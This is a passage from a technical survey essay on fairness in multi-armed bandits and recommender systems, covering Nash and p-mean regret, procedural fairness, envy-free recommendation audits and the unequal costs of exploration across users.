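That guarantee covers the worst case, but in milder cases the algorithm can have more regret than UCB1. On the site with items A, B and C, the basic algorithm would choose at random for about 98,000 of a million rounds, giving it a Nash regret of about 0.03. UCB1's would be about 0.001, because even C pleases one user in five.

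Nash regret is one point on a scale. According to Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Krishna and colleagues generalized it in 2025 to p-mean regret, which replaces the geometric mean of rewards x_1 to x_T with

[(x_1^p + x_2^p + … + x_T^p) / T]^(1/p)

The p-mean is the ordinary average when p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest reward as p falls toward minus infinity. For rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the lowest reward is 0.1, while p = −1 gives 0.18. The designer has to decide how much priority the worse-off should get, and choosing Nash welfare means choosing p = 0.

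### Prospects and actual runs

Ghosh argues that the usual formula misses something. It first averages each patient's reward over all the ways the trial might have gone, and only then takes the geometric mean. It therefore can't detect whether good and bad treatment fall together or apart within one trial. Ghosh's replacement, trajectory-wise Nash regret, takes the geometric mean within each possible run first and then averages over runs:

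μ* − E[(μ(a_1) × μ(a_2) × … × μ(a_T))^(1/T)]

Suppose a trial has two patients and two drugs, one with an expected reward of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and coin tosses decide which drug each patient gets.

| What the coins decide | Usual Nash welfare | Trajectory-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the two patients gets the better drug | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Each patient's drug, with separate coins | 0.5 | 0.4 |
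| One drug for both patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every patient has the same prospects in all three trials, so the usual formula rates the trials equally. The new formula favors trials whose patients have similar outcomes. Ghosh argues for it on the grounds that a trial happens only once, so nobody experiences the average of many runs.

Barman and colleagues had already defined this variant in an appendix and set it aside because it doesn't assess each patient's prospects. The usual formula is right if patients are owed a fair chance, but anyone who objects to unequal outcomes needs Ghosh's. Ghosh's formula has a drawback too, because it rates the third trial highest even though both patients in that trial get the poor drug half the time.

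Ghosh also gives a version that avoids this by dropping the averaging and requiring low Nash regret within the actual run, with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm that first tries the arms in strict rotation meets both standards, with bounds that grow at the same rate as before. But every arm must have an expected reward above zero, because a single trial of an arm with zero expected reward would reduce the whole run's score to zero, however well everyone else did.

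In simulations with 25 arms and up to 10,000 rounds, trajectory-wise regret was higher than the usual regret, and the gap narrowed over time. The simulations can't have used the constants from the proof, because with those constants the rotation ends only when some arm's total reward reaches about 35,000.

### Guaranteeing each user a minimum

Nash welfare does not guarantee any user a specific minimum reward. Manupriya, Himanshu and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* that its protection is only implicit. Suppose two users have opposite tastes, and one needs a third of the best reward available to her while the other needs two thirds. Maximizing Nash welfare splits the rounds equally and fails the second user, although giving the second user twice as many rounds as the first would satisfy both.

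They instead promise user i a fraction C_i of the most that user could get, and then maximize the sum:

U_i(p) ≥ C_i × max_a μ(i, a)

Unlike minimum shares for arms, which guarantee how often each arm is shown, this rule guarantees how much each user benefits. In the café, promising each regular one quarter leads to a policy that chooses arm 1 for 75 percent of the time. Promising one third leads to the same policy as Nash welfare, and promising one half leads to the same policy as protecting the worst-off. No policy can promise all three regulars more than one half. A fair policy certainly exists if the promised fractions add up to at most 1, or if none exceeds 1/m, where m is the number of users or the number of arms, whichever is smaller.

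Over T rounds, the RewardFairUCB algorithm earns at most about √T less total reward than the best fair policy. Users' shortfalls below their guarantees add up to at most about T^(3/4), or 32,000 over a million rounds if we ignore constants. The proven minimum for this total shortfall is √T, or 1,000, so a better algorithm may exist.

The drawback of this flexibility is that someone must set the fractions, and Manupriya and colleagues don't explain why one user should be entitled to twice as much as another. Giving every user the same fraction avoids favoritism, but someone must still choose that fraction, much as someone must choose p for p-mean regret.

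### Comparisons instead of ratings

People often find it easier to say which of two songs they prefer than to rate either. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) studies a system that plays two arms per round and learns which one each user prefers. It assumes that each user has one arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. An arm's score for a user is twice its probability of beating that favorite, so the favorite itself scores 1. The system maximizes the product of users' expected scores.

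The regret is at least of order T^(2/3), and the paper's two algorithms match that rate up to logarithmic factors. The standard single-user problem allows regret of order log T. The problem is harder with many users because the system can score the other arms for a user only by playing that user's favorite, which everyone else may hate.

These scores measure how consistently people choose, which may differ from how much they care. A listener who only slightly prefers jazz to blues, but always picks jazz, gives blues a score of 0, and so does a listener who can't stand blues.

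In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits*, Wang and Xu (2026) consider rewards with several parts, such as speed and price, which users weigh differently. Each user's system picks its own arm and shares estimates with its neighbors over an unreliable network. Worst-case regret grows as √T when the aim is only to find arms that no other arm beats on every part, but their bound grows as T^(3/4) when the aim is Nash welfare. They interpret the gap as the extra regret caused by fairness.

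That conclusion is premature. The proof covers only one algorithm, which does no worse than T^(3/4), so a better algorithm might close the gap. The first target is also easier to meet, because an arm that is the best on price and terrible on everything else counts as a complete success.

### Equal say

Under all these goals, a policy's fairness depends on what people get. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) instead bases fairness on who gets to decide. In its example, two children share a car's seats, and both like the front seat best, then the back right, then the back left. If one always gets the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, they may be equally content overall, but only one of them ever sits in front.

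A policy is procedurally fair if it meets three conditions.

1. Each of the N users controls an equal share, 1/N, of the total probability.
2. Each user's share goes entirely to that user's favorite arm, or among several if they tie.
3. Each arm's probability is the sum of the shares assigned to it.

In the café, this means playing arm 1 two thirds of the time, just as under Nash welfare. Other policies are scored by the largest part of the total probability that can be divided this way. If the café plays each arm half the time, the first regular gets a full third from arm 1, which leaves only a sixth for the second. The third regular gets a full third from arm 2, so the score is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3, or 5/6.

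To learn such a policy, their algorithm keeps a list of the arms that could still be each user's favorite and maximizes the product of the users' chances of getting an arm on their lists. It also explores at random, less and less often. The number of rounds with a wrong list grows more slowly than T, but it depends heavily on the smallest gap between any user's first and second choices, so one nearly indifferent user can slow learning for everyone despite having the least at stake.

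Caiata and colleagues prove that equal say conflicts with the other goals. Suppose one user gets 0.5 from arm 1 and nothing from arm 2, while two others each get 1 from arm 2 and nothing from arm 1.

| Goal | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | First user | Other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Equal rewards | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Highest sum | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

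The proof for Nash welfare uses two users. The first gets 1 from arm 1 and 0.99 from arm 2, and the second gets 0 and 1. Nash welfare always picks arm 2, so the first user never gets their favorite. Giving the users equal say would split the rounds evenly between the arms, which raises the first user's reward by 0.005 and cuts the second's by 0.5. The first user might gladly give up their half of the rounds, but the equal-say rule doesn't let users trade their shares.

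Giving users equal say can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two users have different favorite arms, each worth 1 to the user who prefers it and 0 to the other, and a third arm is worth 0.9 to both. Equal say alternates between the two favorites and never chooses the third arm, so each user gets 0.5 on average. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they hold that being represented has a value that a good second choice can't replace.

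They compared the goals on 7,776 artificial problems with two to ten users, two to ten arms and known rewards, so nothing had to be learned. Policies that aimed at outcomes sacrificed equal say, while procedurally fair policies lost very little equality or total reward. The scoring method almost guarantees that the loss in equality will look small, because it subtracts the average squared difference between users' rewards from 1, after allowing for the lowest difference possible. A policy that leaves every pair of users 0.2 apart still scores at least 0.96.

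The evidence from psychology supports a somewhat different idea, that people want to be heard. Caiata and colleagues cite a woman who left traffic court angry, even though the judge had dismissed her case, because he had never heard her argument. An algorithm that infers people's favorites from their measured rewards gives those people weight in the decision but no chance to state their views.

### Does Nash welfare deserve its standing?

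Much of the literature treats Nash welfare as the default, usually citing Kaneko and Nakamura's 1979 proof that it is the only welfare function satisfying four axioms. Ahmed and Ghasemi list these axioms.

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one policy to another, it ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two policies doesn't depend on which others are available.
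- Anonymity: it doesn't matter who is who.
- Continuity: small changes in preferences don't cause jumps in the ranking.

Barman and colleagues add that moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises Nash welfare, unless too much is lost in the transfer. Changing two people's rewards from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the geometric mean from 0.3 to 0.4, but changing them to 0.5 and 0.12 lowers it to 0.24. Ahmed and Ghasemi also cite Mandal and Gan (2022), who found that, among the common fairness goals they compared, only Nash welfare met all of their axioms for systems with many users.

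A utilitarian can accept all four of Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms, because the plain sum of rewards also satisfies them if everyone's rewards are on one meaningful scale. Their theorem singles out Nash welfare because it assumes that no such scale exists, so one person's gain can't be weighed against another's.

The café example shows why this premise matters. Suppose the third regular's reward from arm 2 is 0.1 instead of 1. Nash welfare still chooses arm 2 a third of the time, because multiplying one person's rewards by a positive constant never changes the best policy. Maximizing the sum still never chooses it. Protecting the worst-off now chooses it 91 percent of the time, which leaves each regular with an average reward of about 0.09. Nash welfare gives the best answer if the 0.1 means only that this customer seldom presses the "like" button. But if the arms are drugs and 0.1 is the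 chance of a cure, it is much harder to defend ignoring the difference.

Egalitarians reject Nash welfare for the opposite reason to utilitarians. They object that it lets large gains for some people outweigh losses to the person with the least. Manupriya and colleagues want guarantees that can be stated in advance, and Caiata and colleagues deny that outcomes alone determine what is fair. The best reply to these critics is a property that Hossain and colleagues mention. Under the Nash policy, no group of users could make some of its members better off and none worse off by taking its proportional share of the rounds (a third of the rounds for a third of the users) and using them as it liked.

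However, both this property and the theorem depend on what counts as zero. If the regulars get 0.5 instead of 0 from music they don't enjoy, the café's best policy under Nash welfare changes from playing arm 1 two thirds of the time to always playing it, even though nobody's tastes have changed. In Nash's original work on bargaining, zero was what each side would get without a deal, which suggests measuring users' benefit relative to what they would have without the system. Multiplying click rates sets zero at no clicks, usually without anyone having chosen that baseline.

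## Envy of other users' recommendations

A personalized service gives users different recommendations, so a user might do better with someone else's. Envy-freeness is the condition that no user would be better off with another user's recommendations.

### Comparing lists, not people

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, give each user m a policy π_m, which sets the probability of recommending each item a in each context x, such as a search query or the song that has just played. Write q_m(x) for how often user m is in context x, and ρ_m(a|x) for m's expected reward from item a there. User m's expected reward from any policy π, whether their own or someone else's, is

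u_m(π) = Σ_x Σ_a q_m(x) × π(a|x) × ρ_m(a|x)

A system is ε-envy-free if, for every pair of users m and n,

u_m(π_n) ≤ u_m(π_m) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Both sides of the inequality measure user m's own reward, so nobody has to judge whether one person's enjoyment equals another's. A rule of equal satisfaction does need that judgment. If one listener clicks on every song she enjoys and another on only half of them, equal click rates mean unequal enjoyment, but either listener's clicks still show which of two playlists suits her better.

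The tolerance weakens this advantage a little. A swap that two users would enjoy equally might raise an eager clicker's click rate by 0.4 but a reluctant clicker's by only 0.04, too little to count as envy under a tolerance of 0.05.

The earlier example of a divided audience shows how envy-freeness differs from the two more common tests. A pleases everyone in the first half of the audience and 60 percent of the second half, B pleases 40 percent of the first half and 80 percent of the second, and C pleases 20 percent of each half.

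| Recommendations | Reward, first half | Reward, second half | Same for all? | Equal satisfaction? | Envy-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to the first half, B to the second | 1.00 | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |
| A to everyone | 1.00 | 0.60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| First half gets A two thirds of the time and B otherwise, second half gets B | 0.80 | 0.80 | No | Yes | Yes |
| B to the first half, A to the second | 0.40 | 0.60 | No | No | No |
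| C to everyone | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only envy-freeness allows the first row, which is the best possible result for both halves. Giving everyone A lowers the second half's satisfaction by 0.2, and equalizing satisfaction lowers the first half's by 0.2 without helping anyone.

Equal satisfaction can also create envy. Suppose the site gains a third group of users, who like A 80 percent of the time and never like B. The site always shows them A. To keep satisfaction equal, the site holds users in the first half to 0.8, but they would get 1 if they received the third group's recommendations.

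### From dividing cake to sharing songs

The idea comes from economics. Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2018), in *Envy-Free Classification*, credit Duncan Foley's 1967 essay *Resource Allocation and the Public Sector* and a 1974 paper by Hal Varian. The standard problems involve things that only one person can have, such as a slice of cake or a room in a shared apartment. Envy is sometimes unavoidable, as when two people want the same painting, so *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) also describes ways to measure how much remains, such as counting the envious people. A recommender system can usually avoid the problem because it can recommend one song to any number of people.

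*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to automated yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, but compares groups instead of individuals. Under its "preferred treatment" rule, a lender may use one formula for men and another for women if each group gets at least as many approvals from its own formula as it would from the other's. In the paper's invented example, one measurement predicts well for women and a different one for men. The most accurate single formula rejects every man. Using two formulas is more accurate, and neither group would get more approvals by swapping. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that some members of a group might still do better under the other formula.

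Balcan and colleagues extended the condition to individuals. Bob's credit card may have higher fees than Alice's, but this is fair if its rewards program suits him better. They wanted an alternative to the older principle of treating similar people similarly, which requires a measure of similarity that may not exist. They also found that a lack of envy within a sample may not carry over to everyone else. If q numbers describe each person, then in some cases any method of extending decisions from a sample of 4^q/2 people (about 524,000 when q is ten) will probably leave envy in the full population. Much smaller samples are enough if the decision rules come from a simple family.

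Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, consider envy-freeness too strict when people's qualifications differ. In their example, a university assigns interviews at a career fair. Three equally good students each want a different employer. Envy-freeness lets all three have their first choice, whereas treating similar people similarly would give them the same lottery over interviews. But a fourth student with much lower grades envies whoever got the interview he wanted. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, he has a complaint only if he would prefer every outcome close enough to the other student's over his own. The less similar the two students are, the further an outcome can be from the other student's and still count as close enough, so he has no complaint when their grades are very different.

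This objection is persuasive for job advertisements, because only one person can fill a vacancy even if a site shows it to everyone. It hardly applies to songs, because nobody needs qualifications to listen to them.

Later work deals with goods that people can't share. *Active Learning for Fair and Stable Online Allocations* (2024) gives a bandit method for finding the division that minimizes the largest envy between any two people. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) considers services, such as dating sites, that recommend people on each side of a market to people on the other. Someone may envy the opportunities another person gets from being recommended. A service can always avoid such envy on both sides at once, but maximizing total welfare doesn't guarantee this.

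If everyone shares one outcome, as in the café, there is nothing to swap. For such cases, Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024), in *Harm Ratio*, instead test whether one person has lost out for the sake of another. An outcome passes if nobody could more than double their reward under an alternative that hurts at most one other person. Even a café that always plays the music two of its three regulars like would pass, because helping the third would hurt both of the others. A version of the test for groups rejects this outcome, and maximizing Nash welfare satisfies that version whenever lotteries between the options are possible.

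### How the audit works

A platform can record how users respond to their own recommendations, but not how they would have responded to other users' recommendations. Do and colleagues therefore treat detecting envy as a bandit problem. For a given user, each arm is another user's recommendation policy. Picking an arm means showing the given user what the other user would have seen in the same context. The goal is to learn whether any arm beats the user's own policy, not to maximize reward.

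Their algorithm, Online Certification of Envy-Freeness (OCEF), keeps a confidence interval for the expected reward from each policy.

1. Start with all the other users' policies active.
2. Choose one of the active policies, for example at random.
3. Show what that policy recommends, with two exceptions. If the interval for the user's own policy is wider than the narrowest interval among the active policies, or if the test might break the loss limit below, show the user's own recommendation instead.
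4. Record the reward and update the intervals.
5. Drop any policy whose interval ends no more than ε above the start of the interval for the user's own policy.
6. If some policy's interval lies entirely above that of the user's own policy, report envy. If no active policies remain, report that there is no envy greater than ε. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The loss limit protects the user during the audit. After every round, the average expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α) × μ_0, where μ_0 is the expected reward from the user's own policy and the auditor chooses α. Suppose a user's own recommendations please her 60 percent of the time, another user's would please her 30 percent of the time, and α is 0.05. The average must stay at 57 percent or higher, so at most one recommendation in ten can come from the other user's policy. Bahar and colleagues' fiduciary duty applies to each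 recommendation separately, whereas this limit applies to the average, so better rounds can offset worse ones.

A finding of envy means that some other policy is better by any amount, while a finding of no envy means that none is better by more than ε. If the true difference is between zero and ε, either finding is correct. Without this overlap, the audit might never end when a policy is exactly at the threshold.

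### Duration and cost

The length of the audit depends on how far each policy is from the point where the algorithm can reach a verdict:

η_k = max(μ_k − μ_0, μ_0 + ε − μ_k)

This distance is never less than ε/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, both verdicts are reliable, the loss limit holds throughout, and the audit of one user ends after a number of recommendations of order

Σ_k 1 / (η_k × min(η_k, α × μ_0))

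ignoring logarithms. The cost to the user, meaning the expected reward lost compared with an ordinary service, is at most of order 1/η_k, added up over the policies that are worse than the user's own.

In the last example, with a tolerance of 0.05, η_k is 0.35 for the other user's policy. If we also ignore constants, this policy adds about 95 recommendations to the audit, and the user loses about three successful recommendations. With a much looser loss limit, it would add only about eight recommendations. A policy exactly as good as the user's own takes about 670 recommendations to rule out under the strict limit, but the user loses nothing because both policies serve them equally well.

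### Why 41 users are enough

Comparing every user with every other would be impossible on a large service. Do and colleagues therefore relax the condition in two ways. A user counts as envious only if more than a fraction γ of all users have recommendations that would be better for them by more than ε. The system passes if at most a fraction λ of its users are envious in this sense. The audit draws users at random and compares each with a random set of policies. The numbers it needs are

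users = ln(3/δ) / λ

policies per user = ln(3 × users / δ) / ln(1/(1 − γ))

both rounded up. If δ is 0.05 and both λ and γ are 0.1, the first formula gives ln(60)/0.1, or 41 users. The second gives ln(2,460)/0.105, or 75 policies. The tolerance ε affects how long each comparison takes but not how many there are.

The total number of users doesn't appear in either formula, for the same reason that a poll of a thousand people can describe a country of any size. If more than a tenth of users are envious, the chance that a random sample of 41 users includes none of them is at most 0.9^41, or 1.3 percent. If more than a tenth of all policies would be better for a given user, the chance that 75 random policies include none of them is below 0.04 percent.

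A service can pass the audit despite a lot of envy. If it has 10 million users, a million could be envious, and every other user could still prefer the recommendations of up to a million people to their own. Lowering λ and γ to 0.01 requires auditing 410 users and about 1,000 policies for each. Failing the audit proves even less, because the audit stops as soon as it finds one user who would gain anything from one other user's recommendations.

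### Tests on music and movies

In 2021, Do and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated users. They used records from about 1,900 users of the music service Last.fm and 2,000 users of MovieLens, with 2,500 items in each dataset. They filled in the missing preferences with a standard prediction method and treated the completed data as each user's true tastes.

In the first test, they compared the best possible recommendations for each user with recommendations chosen under a heavy penalty for unequal satisfaction.

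| | Last.fm, equal satisfaction | Last.fm, best for each user | MovieLens, equal satisfaction | MovieLens, best for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1,552 | 1,726 | 1,671 | 1,761 |
| Average envy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Users envious by more than 0.05 | 61% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

Equalizing satisfaction reduced total utility by 10 percent for Last.fm users and 5 percent for MovieLens users. Average envy is the most each user could gain by swapping recommendations with another user, averaged over all users. It must be zero when everyone gets the best possible recommendations, because no swap could improve them. Real systems, however, have to estimate users' tastes and often get them wrong.

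A second experiment examined envy caused by such errors. The simulated recommender learned from 70 percent of the preference data and summarized each user's tastes with a set number of factors. There was no envy with one factor and high envy with a few, but envy fell again with many factors as the model captured tastes better. Do and colleagues list other possible causes, including sponsored items that go to the wrong people and browsing data that covers some users better than others. Fairness rules for items can also create envy. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (2025) points out that learning itself can too, because some users explore more often than others.

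They then ran the full audit, with 41 users and 75 policies, on music and movie systems that picked each item with a probability proportional to e^(c × predicted score). Both systems were envy-free when c was 5, but had envious users when c was higher (10 in the main text, 15 in the appendix). Users of the envy-free systems lost some reward during the audit, and more when the loss limit was looser. Envious users gained reward because the audit showed them recommendations that suited them better.

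A tighter loss limit sometimes shortened the audit because it forced the algorithm to show the user's own recommendations more often, which narrowed the interval used in every comparison. If the limit was too tight, the audit took longer because the algorithm could rarely test other users' recommendations.

### Passing with a poor list

Envy-freeness can't detect a failure that affects everyone equally. Showing C to everyone in the earlier table is envy-free, although it pleases only one user in five. The one-factor recommender also passed, because with a single factor it could only rank items by popularity and so gave everyone the same recommendations. If a service gives pop songs to all its fans of choral music, they have nothing to envy unless another user is getting choral music.

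A platform could even pass the audit by making its recommendations worse. In the audit experiment, the envy-free systems had the lower c, which made their choices closer to random and therefore more alike. With the divided audience, if the predicted scores equal each half's true success rates, the recommendations please about 89 percent of users when c is 10 but only about 84 percent when c is 5.

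Do and colleagues point out that envy-freeness guarantees good service if the users' policies are varied enough to include one close to the best for any user. This condition is demanding, because even with three items and ten contexts, there are 3^10, or 59,049, policies that could be best for somebody. The test is therefore strictest for services that already personalize heavily.

One remedy is to add a second requirement to envy-freeness. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), a paper on classification, combines it with "rationality", meaning that nobody does worse under their own group's classifier than under a single one trained on everyone. The equivalent for a recommender system would be to serve each user at least as well as the unpersonalized version does. This would rule out personalization that made things worse for some users, but a uniformly poor list would still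 pass.

### Decades of recommendations

The bounds ignore constants, which are large here. For the audit with 41 users and 75 policies, Do and colleagues' formula for the confidence intervals implies that OCEF needs about 20,000 trials to rule out a policy exactly as good as the user's own, even once it knows the user's expected reward almost perfectly. If all 75 policies were as good as the user's own, the audit would take 1.5 million recommendations per user, or 41 years at 100 a day. If every other policy were worse by 0.3, the comparisons would still take about 29,000 recommendations, or most of a year at that rate, and much longer under a strict loss limit.

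Simulated users never leave or change their minds, so the experiments didn't face this problem. The theory assumes that tastes and policies stay fixed, which Do and colleagues consider reasonable if important changes take weeks, but an audit lasting years violates that assumption. A wider tolerance ε would shorten the audit, since the number of trials for a close policy falls with the square of ε. Auditing groups of similar users would also help, because the trials could be spread among the members. Do and colleagues define a version for groups, but it works only if the members of each group have similar tastes and get similar recommendations.

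The auditor must also be able to change what real users see, whereas Cen and Shah's audit uses invented users. Three of the four researchers behind the envy audit worked at Meta, and they describe it as an internal audit. The audit also raises a privacy problem, since showing one user's recommendations to another may reveal the first user's health or sexuality. Do and colleagues leave the auditor to resolve this problem and the ethics of experimenting on users.

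Measuring tastes by clicks can also hide the effects of past discouragement. Do and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which women saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs than equally qualified men. An envy audit would test whether women click more on the ads that men get. If years of discouragement had taught women not to click on such ads, the audit would find no envy. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) studies a related case, in which people adapt their behavior to the algorithm that classifies them. It defines envy-freeness by whether anyone would prefer to belong to another group, given that adaptation. This definition accounts for deliberate responses to an algorithm but not for changes in people's preferences.

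### Envy in recorded data

Researchers can estimate envy much faster from past data. As in a standard accuracy test, they hide some of each user's past choices and check how well the user's recommendations match them, but they also check other users' recommendations against the same choices. Rampisela (2026) did this for seven recommenders in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*. The table gives the share of users who could gain more than 0.05 in precision from another user's list. Precision is the fraction of a ten-item list that matches the user's hidden choices.

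| Dataset | Lowest share of envious users | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Last.fm (music) | 62% | 68% |
| QK-video (videos) | 39% | 91% |
| MovieLens, 10 million ratings | 47% | 71% |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 59% | 71% |

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. In a list of ten, a gain of more than 0.05 means at least one extra match, and each user's list is compared with thousands of others. On Last.fm, users' own lists averaged fewer than two matches, so for many users, another list could be slightly better by chance. Under Do and colleagues' relaxed test, these users would count as envious only if more than a tenth of the lists were better than their own.

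The results also support the objection about poor lists. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, the recommender with the least envy was also the least accurate, with a precision of 0.11 compared with 0.14 to 0.15 for the others.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, criticize the envy measures. Computing them took 4 to 34 minutes per recommender, because every user's list has to be scored for every other user. In an artificial test, they gave everyone relevant items, then switched another 10 percent of users to irrelevant ones at each step. The share of envious users tended to rise as more lists became bad, whereas the researchers had expected unfairness to peak when half the users had bad lists and to disappear once everyone did.

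This seems correct, though they regard it as a flaw. A list that is useless to one user may contain something another would like, so people with bad lists can still have good reason to envy each other. The test assumes that fairness means equal satisfaction, an idea that proponents of envy-freeness reject.

Rampisela and colleagues also report that the average of users' largest envy never exceeds 0.0052, and conclude that this measure barely distinguishes between recommenders. That figure doesn't fit the others. If at least 62 percent of Last.fm users could gain more than 0.05, the average largest gain across all Last.fm users must be above 0.03. The values reported for plain average envy, about 0.09 on Last.fm, would fit, so the two labels may have been swapped.

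Their own measure takes the difference in satisfaction between each pair of users, giving more weight to pairs with similar histories. Computing it takes under 40 seconds, and it would not penalize a service for satisfying two very different users unequally. But it requires comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, and a service could improve its score by making its most satisfied users less satisfied.

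## Unequal costs of exploration among users

A bandit algorithm can learn about an untested option only by giving it to someone. If the option is poor, that person gets a worse result, while later users benefit from what the algorithm learned. Regret adds up these losses over all rounds, so it can be low even if the same people receive most of the untested options.

### When more data makes things worse

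Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that a small group of users can be worse off sharing a system with a large group, even though the large group supplies more data. Their example is a navigation system that directs drivers to one destination over either of two bridges with unknown travel times. The majority, 95 percent of all drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95 percent can reach only the bottom bridge, and the other 5 percent can use either. The system therefore chooses a bridge for only one driver in 400, and all of these drivers belong to the minority.

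LinUCB favors options it has little data on. If it serves everyone, the majority soon provides plenty of data on the top bridge, so LinUCB tends to send drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If it serves only the minority, most of its data is about the bottom bridge, so it tends to send drivers who have a choice over the top one. The majority's presence therefore harms the minority if the top bridge is better and helps the minority if the bottom bridge is better.

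Suppose the bridges' expected rewards differ by 1/√T, where T is the number of trips. In the harmful case, the minority's regret is of order √T, but it would have stayed below a constant if LinUCB had served the minority alone. Raghavan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always match the better of these two results. The bridges are so similar that even data from the whole run can't reliably show which is better, so any algorithm must do badly in at least one of the two cases.

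But the losses are small. In a million trips, about 2,500 drivers have a choice, and each loses 0.001 if they take the wrong bridge, so the minority can lose at most about 2.5 in total. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because the difference between the bridges depends on the number of trips. They argue that if the difference is fixed, sharing a system harms no group in the long run.

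Raghavan and colleagues also found conditions under which no user has to try an option for the sake of others. A greedy algorithm always picks the option that looks best, so it never sacrifices one user for later ones, but it can get stuck on a poor option. They proved that this is not a serious risk in a linear bandit problem if every feature varies slightly at random and data arrive in batches, because the natural variety among users and options then provides enough information without deliberate exploration. The greedy algorithm's average regret is then the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, and the majority's harm to the minority nearly disappears. The bridge example doesn't meet these conditions, because each driver either can or can't reach a given bridge, with no slight random variation.

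### Learning from other people's tests

Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, study how much exploration a person can avoid by watching others, for example by reading other diners' restaurant ratings on Yelp. In their model, several people choose from the same arms, each picking one per round. A self-reliant person learns only from their own results, while a free rider also sees everyone else's.

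A self-reliant person's regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, t, but a free rider's can stay below a constant. To keep regret low, the self-reliant person must keep trying every arm, about ln t times each. With enough of this data, the free rider's chance of misjudging the best arm in round t falls so quickly that the expected total number of mistakes is finite, even over infinitely many rounds. The free rider may not need to see the rewards. If the self-reliant person's regret grows more slowly than t, that person must be picking the best arm most of the time, so the free rider can identify it from how often each arm is picked.

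Free riding is harder when tastes differ. In the linear version, each person gives different weights to an option's features, such as a restaurant's noise level or its choice of vegetarian dishes. The free rider can still have constant regret if their weights are a suitable combination of other people's, but they need to know those people's weights and the rewards. If they lack either, their regret can again grow with log t.

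This isn't obviously unfair, despite the paper's title. The self-reliant diner would have made the same visits anyway and loses nothing when someone reads the review. The case for unfairness is stronger when a single algorithm serves everyone, because the algorithm then determines who explores.

### Dividing the tests between groups

Baek and Farias study that case. Suppose that half of all patients are older and half are younger. Each group has a standard drug, with an expected reward of 0.5 for older patients and 0.7 for younger ones. Both groups could also take a new drug, which in fact has an expected reward of 0. An algorithm has to test the new drug often enough to rule out that it is better than the standard ones.

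If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, ruling out a drug that is worse by Δ takes about 2 ln T / Δ² tests. Over a million rounds, that is about 111 tests for the older patients and 56 for the younger. If the groups share their data, 111 tests are enough for both, because data showing that the drug's mean reward is below 0.5 also show that it is below 0.7. Each test lowers an older patient's expected reward by 0.5 and a younger patient's by 0.7, so total regret is lowest if only older patients test the drug.

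An upper-confidence-bound algorithm automatically leaves almost all of the exploration to older patients. While nobody takes the new drug, its upper bound slowly rises. When the bound passes 0.5, the next older patient gets the drug, and the result narrows the confidence margin again. The bound hardly ever reaches 0.7, so younger patients almost never take the drug.

Baek and Farias proved that under every algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret, a group gains nothing from sharing data if its best option is worse than every other group's. Its regret is the same as if it had learned alone. The algorithm tests options on this group because its members give up the least by trying them. Bahar and colleagues' fiduciary duty has a similar weakness, since it protects users least when their alternatives are poor.

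Baek and Farias propose a remedy based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. They calculate how much each group's regret falls compared with learning alone, multiply these reductions, and choose the division of tests with the highest product. If older patients did all the testing, their reduction would be zero, and so would the product. The following table gives each group's regret over a million rounds, based on Baek and Farias's long-run formulas.

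| Who tests the new drug | Older patients' regret | Younger patients' regret |
|---|---|---|
| Each group, for itself | 55 | 39 |
| Only older patients | 55 | 0 |
| Both, by Nash bargaining | 41 | 20 |
| Both, with equal regret | 32 | 32 |

Under the Nash solution, younger patients do about a quarter of the tests. Total regret rises from 55 to 61, and both groups do better than they would alone.

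The algorithm that achieves this, PF-UCB, works as follows.

1. For each group, find the available arm with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. Use the current estimates to calculate what share of each arm's tests each group should do under the Nash solution.
3. When someone arrives, check whether any arm from step 1 is available to them and has had less than their group's share of tests from that group. If so, pick it.
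4. Otherwise, pick the arm that looks best for them on the evidence so far.

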